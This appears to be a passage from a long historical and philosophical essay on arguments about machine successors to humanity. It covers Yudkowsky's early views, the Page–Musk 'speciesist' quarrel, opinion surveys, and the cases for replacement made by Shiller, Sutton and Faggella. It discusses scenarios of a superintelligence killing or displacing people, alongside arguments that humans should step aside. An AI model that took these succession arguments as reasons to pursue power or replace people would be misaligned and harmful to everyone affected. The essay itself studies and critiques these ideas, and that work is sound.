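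Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* dates his doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His answer was that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But people with that preference would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that honoured it, and the conflict would delay a superintelligence that might be needed to find out what was right. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. He felt that someone who helps out of altruism should really be doing what he thinks he is doing. So he began working out a "backup" morality for an AI.

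By this account, Yudkowsky began planning for human survival to avoid a conflict and be fair to a funder. He wrote in 2008 that his reasons hadn't mattered, because what changed him was having to think in detail about how to put a morality into a machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that he treated Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan, which let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, while still hurrying to start programming.

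In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced the end of his old theory to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story involved a physical effect that forced the future into a particular outcome without any thought. He already counted human intelligence and natural selection as ways of shaping the future, and this third example led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process could steer towards anything, so it need not aim at what was right. He then saw that his 1997 AI design would have killed everyone and turned all it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. Presumably a machine that had not yet found its real goal would keep collecting things useful for any goal.

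Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this realisation to late 2002. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write an AI.

### Checking the story against the record

Yudkowsky warned readers that he might misremember the important events. He wrote that he was "not really sure what order they happened in, let alone what year", and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. He found his old writing too painful to reread, but it is still available, and it supports some parts of his account better than others.

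| Subject | What he remembered in 2008 | What the dated texts contain | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | He saw the danger in 1997 or 1998 and kept his plan | In March 1999 he used a coming war as a reason to hurry | Yes |
| Danger from AI | Until about 2001 he assumed there was none | In September 1998 he thought AIs might use people for atoms; in 1999 his odds of benevolence ranged from 10% to 70% | No |
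| Wanting to live whatever morality requires | He thought of it in 2000 | Bostrom put a similar point to him in December 1998 | Only in part |
| A backup morality | He began on it in 2000, when Atkins was paying for the institute | In March 2000 he planned to adopt altruism if there was no objective purpose | On the year, but the institute dates from July |
| Giving up haste | Late 2002 | A text of 9 December 2002 still mentions time running out | Unclear |

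The most serious disagreement is about danger. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky said he had treated any movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". But in *Singularity Analysis*, which he announced on the extropians' list on 7 September 1998, he listed the death of everyone among the possible outcomes and said he did not know what a superintelligence would want. He had seen the danger and was prepared to accept it, because he expected a superintelligence that killed people to have a good reason.

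Someone who read only his 2008 posts would think that he had overlooked a risk. He left out the messages in which he denied that his first allegiance was to humanity, which are harder to forgive. He probably didn't do this to look better, since he repeatedly called himself a fool and was writing about how he had reasoned.

He dated the question to 2000 and also left out that other people had raised it earlier. In December 1998 Bostrom was urging designers to build moral drives into superintelligences, and he told Yudkowsky that, whether or not it was moral, people would want the machines to be kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He feared that a careless definition of "human" would keep people alive forever, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He gave a 1% chance that built-in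 rules could produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

His fear of a badly specified goal was reasonable, and he later raised a version of it against Hibbard. But in his reply to Bostrom, he assumed that there was a moral truth for the rules to violate. The question of 2000 was about a world without moral truth, so he could no longer answer that protecting people would be immoral. This may be why the question troubled him when Bostrom's version had not.

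Yudkowsky's memory of Atkins raises a smaller problem, because he described his fallback to den Otter four months before the institute existed. Either Atkins was supporting the work before the institute was founded, or Yudkowsky later attached the idea to the wrong occasion.

No dated text confirms that Yudkowsky stopped wanting to rush to build AI in late 2002. One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted him as writing on 9 December 2002 that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that too few people cared enough to fund it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader couldn't tell whether he wrote this before or after he changed his mind. He could have written it at either time, because a person can believe that time is short and still refuse to start programming. Another reader, commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, thought most of the change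 had happened about a year earlier and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, but may have been remembering a different change.

### Facts, values and caution

Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do, what matters, and how much risk to take, though not all at the same time.

His factual beliefs changed in two steps. By September 1998 he no longer assumed that a moral superintelligence would keep people alive, and in late 2002, by his own account, he stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be moral. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he had never before quite admitted that his old design would "pointlessly" wipe out the human species. The word is significant because he had been willing for years to contemplate an extinction that served a purpose.

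The change in Yudkowsky's values is harder to date. In March 2000 he put concern for people second, but by 2004 it was the starting point of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The 2008 posts make this look like the correction of a mistake about the word "right". That can't be the whole explanation, because den Otter didn't believe in an objective good either, yet he cared mainly about himself. Yudkowsky's manifestos had shown real feeling for the dying, so he probably cared about people all along but had put something else first.

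Yudkowsky learned about caution last, and he summed up the lesson as the discovery that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had known that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but he had assumed that a Singularity could not go wrong once it began. This fits his 1999 plans, which gave every Singularity the same value. He had also judged his project against its rivals, as if being the best candidate were enough. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares starting without sufficient knowledge to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, where excellent arguments for taking the step would not stop the mine from going off.

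That is true, but waiting can also be fatal. In 1999 he believed that waiting would probably lead to a war that killed everyone, and if he had been right, caution would have killed him too. The landmine comparison shows why good arguments don't make a gamble safe, but it doesn't show that a particular gamble is worse than the alternative.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, wrote in the comments that he expected making AI friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who finished the safety work before building would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting there sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This is a fair answer to a developer tempted to hurry, but a less careful developer could still win, so waiting until it is safe to proceed protects people only if every developer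 waits.

### What the participants say now

In material published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued against racing to build superintelligence, but wrote that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky added that he had spent several years as an accelerationist before recognising "that AI alignment didn't come free".

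That short version simplifies the story even more than the posts of 2008 did. It describes a man who underestimated how hard it would be to get a good result, and omits the years when he was willing to let a superintelligence decide whether people should live. But the statement about tragedy is good evidence of what he and Soares now want, because it is recent, they chose the words themselves, and it doesn't make their case for stopping any easier to argue. They object to the minds they expect hurried developers to produce, not to greater minds as such.

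They also answered an argument that Yudkowsky himself had used in *The Singularitarian Principles*, that delay condemns people to die of old age. Rushing would not save those people, they wrote, because a superintelligence built in haste would kill them too. They recommended medical research, narrower AI and preserving the brains of the dying until medicine could revive them. They pointed out that nobody had asked the sick whether they wanted to put their families at risk for a cure, a question of consent that had hardly figured in Yudkowsky's 1999 calculations.

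More still cites ageing as a reason to use advanced AI. On 9 January 2026 he debated AI online with Yudkowsky, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the designer Natasha Vita-More, all veterans, like him, of the extropians' list. According to Mindplex, More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, since everyone now living is dying of age. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't need to hate people to kill them if it has another use for their atoms. He had also written about spare atoms in 1998, but at that time he thought an AI's other use for them might be good.

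Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers cannot inspect the workings of the systems they build. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules, and said he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that required a conventional war. The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. The four also discussed augmenting human brains, which More had favoured in 1999, but Yudkowsky was sceptical. Vita-More said that the group, who had known each other for decades, were "not aligned".

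Mindplex's writer belongs to what he calls the hardline pro-AI camp and watched an edited video of the debate instead of seeing it live, so his summary is a better guide to the speakers' positions than to how well they defended them. He mentions that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he himself might have invented the example, made famous by Bostrom, of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Their discussion did not settle who thought of it first, which gives historians reason to be careful with participants' memories of where an idea came from.

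### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is supposed to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, for wanting to protect humans from AI. This is the best-known conversation about machine successors, but no mailing-list archive records it.

Walter Isaacson described Musk's quarrel with Page in his biography of Musk, published in September 2023. *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, a Fox Business article relaying his account, places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk argued that without safeguards AI might replace humans entirely, and Page thought he was wrong to mind so much. Isaacson began following Musk for the book years after the party, so he must have relied on other people's memories.

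That December, the *New York Times* gave a different date. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* repeats its account, which places the argument at a three-day party in the Napa Valley for Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, arranged by his then wife, Talulah Riley. Musk later called the insult "the last straw". Business Insider India's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) repeated this version on 4 December. The two men clashed over AI more than once, so both dates may be correct, and later accounts may have combined separate arguments.

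At least one widely read essay combined the two remarks. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) opens by quoting Business Insider on the 2015 insult, followed by Musk's reply that he was indeed pro-human. The reply comes from Isaacson, who dated it to 2013. Business Insider included that date, but the essay's quotation omits the sentence giving it, so the remarks read as a single exchange.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page argue, gave an earlier account in *Life 3.0* (2017). He described Page's passionate case that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and wrote that Page had accused Musk of being speciesist. Because Tegmark's book appeared six years before Isaacson's, Musk is unlikely to have invented the insult later. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which introduces a *Wall Street Journal* essay about the book's story, refers to a "2017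 conversation", apparently mistaking the book's publication year for the year of the argument.

The quarrel's consequences are less certain than the insult. Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, and several retellings, including Xataka On's *Larry Page Once Considered Giving Elon Musk His Fortune to Colonize Mars*, link Musk's role in AI to the quarrel. But Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, reported that Page "refused to hang out" after Musk hired away Page's top worker. If the hiring ended the friendship, the break resulted from Musk's plans for AI rather than causing them.

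Musk also has an interest in the version where he stood up for humanity. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April 2026 that he had repeated the insult in connection with the trial over OpenAI, where his reasons for helping to found the company were in dispute. Musk repeating his own account adds no new evidence for it, however many outlets print it.

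People usually remember the gist of an argument better than its wording or date. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Page defended digital minds and called Musk something like a speciesist, but risky to rely on the exact wording. It is riskier still to infer that Page welcomed human extinction. In the *New York Times* version, he expected people to merge with machines, and various kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. This resembles Moravec's forecast and has the same weakness. But someone who expects such a merger may not think he is predicting anybody's death, and none of these accounts records what Page thought should happen to people who refuse.

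## Surveys, experiments and counts of opinion

Page's remark, even if Musk remembered it accurately, is one man's opinion. A claim circulates online that 5 to 10% of people in AI development hold such opinions. It appears to come from Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety. Critch wrote that, as he recalled, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% had argued that it would be good.

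Critch offered this estimate as an impression from conversations. People who discuss extinction with a safety researcher may differ from colleagues who never raise the subject, and some of them probably enjoy shocking him. If he had talked to 200 people, 10% would be 20, which is enough to show that the view exists in the field but is only weak evidence of how common it is among people he never met.

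### What researchers have told pollsters

The same two numbers appear with a different meaning in a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers about the future of their field. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably severe. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer to each version in 2023 was 5% or 10%. A median of 5% means that at least half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more, but it doesn't show how they felt about that outcome.

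AI Impacts also asked every respondent a similar question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". This wording labels extinction as extremely bad, so a researcher who would welcome machine heirs could say how likely he thought extinction was but had no way to object to the label.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to the values behind the disagreement. It reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, as well as members of the public, about machine consciousness and emotion. Of the researchers, 254 were asked whether AI that suffers could ever exist. This question matters to people who would accept successors only if the successors felt something. But someone who believes that machines will one day suffer might conclude that nobody should build them.

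Other writers describe people who would accept replacement by AI but don't count how many there are. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price that called them "cheerful apocalyptics" and treated them as a third camp alongside optimists and doomers. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that "a large fraction" of people involved in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

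Even an exact count of utilitarians would not show how many would take that risk. By Bostrom's arithmetic, some utilitarians should wait almost indefinitely for a little more safety, and others should reject any succession that kills people now alive. Some utilitarians would certainly accept replacement, but finding out how many would require a survey that asks them about it.

### The public and the end of the species

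Recent polls of the public show a similar gap between expecting extinction and accepting it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter thought extinction possible but did not rank AI as important.

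Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting extinction therefore seems to have made very little difference to whether people put AI in their top two, though the groups are so small that rounding could affect the comparison.

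"Don't care" is still a strong description of these voters. Each could name only two issues, so someone who couldn't pay the rent may have named that instead of extinction. Others may have thought extinction likely but distant, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. None of these reasons implies that they would find it acceptable for machines to replace them.

Psychologists have asked more directly how bad extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit for about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all ranked extinction worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between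 80% dead and everyone dead. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Under the plain wording, a little less than a quarter of the American participants thought the last 20% of deaths made a bigger difference than the first 80%. Most chose the first 80%, which is a natural answer for somebody counting the dead, since four times as many people die in that step. But that count leaves out everyone who would have lived later if the survivors had rebuilt.

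Other participants read a version in which the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and nearly half of them found extinction uniquely bad. Nobody dies early in that version, so the remaining loss is the end of the species, and more people noticed it without deaths to think about. The share rose to about three quarters among participants who were told that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a long future better than the present in every way.

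A few added sentences more than tripled the proportion of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The experiment measures the effect of each change in wording well, because it assigned the versions at random. No single figure from it represents the public's real opinion, since most people had probably never considered the matter and were working out an answer on the spot.

But in all these versions, humanity dies out and nothing takes its place. People who minded losing a wonderful future may have minded because it was wonderful or because it was human, and these reasons lead to opposite views of replacement by machines. To separate them, a researcher would need another ending in which everyone dies and machines enjoy the same wonderful future. A second group could read about machines that take over after people stop having children, and comparing the two groups' answers would show how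 much of the resistance is to killing.

### De Garis's votes

The poll from the period that came closest to the subject was an informal vote by lecture audiences. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, de Garis wrote that he usually ended his lectures by asking for a yes-or-no vote. The question was whether listeners personally felt that humanity should build artilects, his godlike machines, even though very advanced ones might choose to exterminate people.

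De Garis wrote that his audiences usually split about 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60 between Cosmists, who would build the machines, and Terrans, who would not. He didn't give dates or say how many people voted. If each audience had about a hundred people drawn from an evenly divided group, chance alone would usually produce results between 40% and 60%, so the variation he saw need not mean that his audiences differed.

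They also weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to attend a lecture on artificial brains. They had just heard only one account of the choice, from a speaker who was building such brains himself, and an audience's opinion can change a great deal during one event. At an Intelligence Squared debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of AI", the share of the audience that distrusted AI rose from 30% to 59% over the evening. In an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an attendee suspected that the "Don't" in the motion had also led some people to vote for the wrong side the first time.

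Votes on de Garis's question are not a reliable measure of support for succession. People who vote yes accept a risk of extinction, not extinction itself, and de Garis didn't tell voters how large the risk was. One person might vote yes because she thinks the machines would almost certainly be harmless, even though she would consider the death of humanity the worst thing that could happen. Another might vote no because he expects the machines to kill everyone, even though he thinks they would be worth more than humans.

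De Garis thought that such an even split would make the coming war more bitter. But he also noticed that most people were "highly ambivalent", as he was, and his yes-or-no question gave them no way to express it. If voters on both sides had serious doubts, an even split is weak evidence of two camps ready to fight. The question also had no option for people who hoped to become artilects themselves.

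### Surveys of transhumanists

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, and more than 1,100 responded. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (2007), James Hughes reported the ten questions on which respondents agreed most. Those most relevant to machine successors appear below, slightly shortened.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Do people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities? | 95% |
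| Does openness to new technology give us a better chance of benefiting from it than a ban? | 94% |
| Would it be good if people could become many times more intelligent? | 92% |
| Does your ethical code favour the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial intellects? | 81% |
| Would it be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer? | 80% |
| Would you consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person? | 78% |

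The other four concerned religion, abortion and cloning. None of the ten was about replacement by machines. Hughes and his colleagues wanted statements that would identify a transhumanist, so they picked ones on which the members agreed. A question that divided members, as succession divided the extropians, would have been useless for that purpose.

The question about sentient beings is the easiest to misread. Someone who cares about the well-being of artificial minds has a reason to treat them decently, as they would if they cared about dogs, but has not thereby agreed to be replaced by them. The question also covers humans, so anyone who answered yes endorsed the well-being of the people whom hostile machines would kill.

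The uploading question measures, if anything, a wish to survive. It offers a choice between uploading and ceasing to exist as a conscious person, and it assumes that the upload would be the same person. Someone who considers a human body far better than a computer could still say yes. Hughes also cited a pilot study by William Bainbridge with 430 respondents, roughly a hundred of them transhumanists. Only about a third of the atheists and agnostics in that study supported scanning and uploading minds. The gap between a third and 78% probably reflects differences in both the respondents and the wording, and the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

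The association published a third survey in January 2008. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a post on the blog *Biopolitical Times*, Reynolds (2008) noted that almost a third of respondents predicted that emerging technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", and that only 46% believed humans and posthumans would be able to coexist in one society. Reynolds concluded that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm.

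Reynolds may have been right about some of them. But a reader of Vinge could take a cataclysmic change to mean one on the scale of the Singularity, which many members hoped would be good. The 54% who didn't affirm that humans and posthumans could coexist may have included people who weren't sure and people who expected the two to live apart in peace. Posthumans in this sense are also mostly enhanced people, so the question concerns relations between descendants of the same species. Reynolds granted that it was unclear how far the respondents had thought through what their answers implied.

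Most other counts from those years concern dates or labels. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which Vincent Müller and Bostrom first published in 2016, mentions an informal survey of August 2007 by Bruce Klein, then of the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente. Klein asked when AI might exceed human level. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked people when machines would match humans, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. Respondents were estimating when they might face the choice between human survival and successor minds, and their dates don't show whether they dreaded such machines or longed for them.

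In July 2012 a survey funded by the Terasem Movement drew 818 responses in just over a week. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) used it to describe what transhumanists want, believe and predict. Anyone could take part, so the most enthusiastic readers probably did. A year later, *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reported that almost half of the respondents to another survey supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. Hughes took singularitarianism to imply belief in a future millennial event. Even Yudkowsky's stricter definition had included both people who expected extinction and people who expected paradise.

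These results don't show what people believed on the extropians' list, where a few frequent writers did most of the arguing about extinction. The association's first survey came five years after den Otter and Yudkowsky's 1999 exchange, and its membership only partly overlapped with the list's. Individuals also changed their minds. If Yudkowsky had filled in a questionnaire in 2005, his answers would not have shown what he believed in 1999.

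## Later philosophy and history of replacement by AI

"Human extinction" can mean the end of our species, or the end of both our species and anything that might have succeeded it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, drew this distinction and used it to accuse Yudkowsky and other AI-risk thinkers of caring about only the second. Other philosophers and AI researchers have argued that machines should replace people or inevitably will, often without mentioning the transhumanists and roboticists who said so first.

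### What "extinction" can mean

Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction. In Salon (2023), Torres defined terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, and final extinction as that disappearance with no successors to take our place. If everyone uploaded their minds and the last human body died, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction.

Neither term specifies how the species ends, so a massacre by machines and a peaceful handover to them can both be terminal extinction without final extinction. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) therefore also distinguished the process of Going Extinct from the subsequent state of Being Extinct.

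Torres sorts opinions about how bad extinction would be into three groups:

- Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct.
- Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is bad as well, because of what the world then lacks, such as future lives, art or a finished science.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. Most people who hold them still condemn killing anyone to get there.

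The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. That is more than sixty thousand times the current population, so anyone who counts the loss of those future lives will think the deaths of people alive today are a small part of the harm of extinction.

Machine successors complicate this because they might make up for some of the losses. The table shows what each view implies for three endings, and divides further-loss views by whether only human lives count.

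| View | Machines kill everyone and flourish | People freely stop having children and machines flourish | People freely stop having children and nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad, because people die | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss, counting any good life | Bad, though the machines' lives may outweigh the deaths | Perhaps no loss at all | Very bad |
| Further loss, counting only human life and culture | Very bad | Bad | Bad |
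| Pro-extinctionist, because life holds too much suffering | Terrible to go through, and better afterwards only if the machines suffer less than we do | Better only if the machines suffer less | Better |

Two people can both say that they oppose human extinction and still disagree about whether it would be bad for AI successors to replace our species, because they may mean different things by "humanity". Some longtermists, who think the far future matters more than almost anything else, use the word for our species plus any successors with a comparable moral status. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the ethics of extinction, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways and have not clearly agreed on what it means.

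### Do the people who warn of doom care about the species?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns of human extinction. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres claimed that the two "only care about final extinction", that they value our species as a means of producing digital successors, and that they hid this from their readers.

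The best evidence for the charge comes from Yudkowsky's own conversations. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him, adding, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Daniel Faggella, who advocates succession, that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but he said nobody faces this choice. On another occasion he wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones.

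Torres is right that Yudkowsky doesn't insist on the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky's answer to Faggella is close to what he told the extropians in 1998, except that he now specifies what the successors must be like.

The claim that he cares *only* about successors is harder to defend. In the conversation about children, he said that he could see the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth and refuse any upgrade to their brain. He would have little reason to offer this choice if he valued people only as a means to their successors. He and Soares have also shown concern for the dying and for the consent of the sick, which counts against the claim. His answer to Faggella does show that he would give up everyone's life for a large enough gain, but he called this a sacrifice, which implies that he values those lives.

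Torres also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park, and reads it as a proposal to eliminate humanity. But the same passage describes a happy future of "beings of light" who live in computers powered by the Sun. The humans may have moved into those computers, and whether they would then have died depends on the old disagreement about whether a person survives uploading.

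All these quotations are Yudkowsky's. Torres's evidence against Soares consists of statements that Soares and Yudkowsky wrote together and a report from their institute, which says that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. This shows that Soares wants such systems eventually, but not what he thinks should happen to humans afterwards. As for secrecy, the book's online material states the same hope openly. Someone who read only the printed book could easily miss it, which is a fair complaint about the book but not evidence of a hidden plan.

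Torres argues that the outcome is the same whether or not anyone can control a superintelligence, because our species will die out either way. The outcomes are the same only if Going Extinct, the process of dying out, doesn't matter. In one, an uncontrolled machine kills eight billion people, while in Yudkowsky's hopeful version, people change themselves or have a different kind of child. Torres has professed something close to an equivalence view, on which there would be nothing wrong with the second ending if everyone freely chose it. But in the Truthdig article, Torres also asks readers to value the species "as an end in itself", which is a further-loss view.

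These claims can be reconciled in a way that gives Torres a better argument. Torres expects posthumans to leave ordinary people "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered" long before the last of them dies. If so, the choice to stop having human children might be about as free as a farmer's choice to sell after a dam has flooded the valley. Yudkowsky's good intentions towards people who refuse upgrades don't answer this argument, because he won't be running that world.

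Torres is less convincing on how common the wish for extinction is. In the 2025 article on health care, Torres denies that digital succession is a fringe view and writes that "some" in the technology sector see it as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark had used that phrase to describe the opinion of one man, Larry Page. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, but said yes when pressed. His hesitation is odd, but it is poor evidence that he wants humanity to go extinct.

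### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued explicitly in a 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, that our species should die out. He assumed that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity to love. He also assumed that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody can satisfy.

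He then argued for what he called the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that if people can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much themselves, they ought to, even if doing so changes who is born. Hardly anyone denies that we shouldn't make ourselves slightly better off in ways that harm future generations much more, for example by heating the planet. A critic might accept this rule against harm but reject the rule about helping, since doing harm is usually worse than failing to do good.

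Shiller replied that this distinction doesn't hold over long periods. A policy that heats the planet also changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people who grow up on the hotter planet would never have existed under another policy, so it hasn't made any of them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it produces a worse-off population instead of a better-off one. By that standard, it is also wrong to go on producing humans when we could produce happier machines.

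The rest of Shiller's argument is that humans need a great deal of land, energy and material, which could instead support artificial creatures with better lives. He concluded that once it is possible to make such creatures, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He ruled out force and suicide. He suggested that each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and that the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He left open whether people are obliged to do this, and accepted that anyone who wanted natural children might have a right to them.

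Shiller demands much more of a successor than Moravec did. Its life must be better for the successor itself, which rules out both a brilliant machine that feels nothing and one that survives by preying on others.

His argument depends heavily on scarcity. He wrote about how to use the Earth's resources, but if the machines can leave Earth, there may be room for everyone. By Bostrom's estimate, the Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. Reserving one for humans would take one ten-trillionth of the resources of a civilisation that size, so it would gain almost nothing from human extinction. If the machines can't leave yet, humans could wait until they can.

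Then there is what happens if he is wrong about consciousness. Shiller didn't defend that assumption at length, and he called it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind existed. Let *c* be the probability that the machines are conscious, and let *k* be the number of human lives that their lives are worth, for the same resources, if they are. Unconscious machines count for nothing. Replacement then has the higher expected value if

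*c* × *k* > 1

If machines could fit the value of a thousand human lives into the space of one, any probability above one in a thousand that they were conscious would be enough to justify replacing humanity. Humanity would then be right to die out even if there were a 99.8% chance that nobody left on Earth would feel anything. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to keep both humans and machines until more is known, and Shiller's gradual method would allow that for quite a long time.

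He considered the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He answered that machines could be more varied than we are, and that if humans are worth preserving as a species, a token number in small communities would be enough. But a species with a few thousand members is not extinct, so with this reply he gives up the conclusion he set out to prove and is left arguing for a much smaller human population. He also admitted that readers could treat the whole argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

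### Sutton, Faggella and the view from the universe

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that Hibbard relied on, thinks people will have little say in the matter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and there is no consensus about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
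3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people whom AI has augmented. The last step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings will gain power, is the most doubtful. Power among humans also depends on law, numbers and inherited wealth, so the most intelligent people often don't rule. The step is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, but even then it doesn't show that the more intelligent beings will use their power well.

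Sutton wanted people to be proud of this future. He divided the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. People can already make intelligent beings by having children, he said, but they don't understand how those beings work, whereas designers do. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommended meeting AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

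Current AI doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Developers train their systems on vast amounts of data and can explain only part of what goes on inside them, so they are in roughly the position Sutton ascribes to parents. That may make AI more like a child, but it removes his reason for thinking that a designed mind is a great advance on a born one.

In the interview, Sutton said that we can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them just because they were relatives. He would want to know what kind of change was coming before agreeing to it. Sutton answered that people's attitudes depend on how good they think things are now. He thought things were "pretty bad", and he didn't want humans to feel entitled to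 a good position forever just because they were here first.

Patel suggested that people might give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole future. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give it. But he endorsed the principle that change should be voluntary.

Sutton's idea that succession should be voluntary is the most attractive thing he says about it, but it conflicts with the rest of his argument. If succession will happen whatever anyone wants, it isn't voluntary for people who don't want it. He might mean that nobody should be forced to merge with a machine or give up a house to one, but then someone has to enforce that rule against the most powerful beings on the planet. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that Sutton wants people to resist calls for centralised control of AI because the authorities would abuse it. Hanson has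 the same fear, with good reason. But without any authority, people who refuse would have to depend on the machines' goodwill, and Sutton's four steps require only that the machines be intelligent.

Faggella sets a higher standard with his "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and kinds of value. This excludes the paperclip machine, but it isn't clear who could certify a candidate. Humans could check its highest values only if they understood them, and in that case the candidate may not be as far above us as he hopes.

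### Which machines would be worth having?

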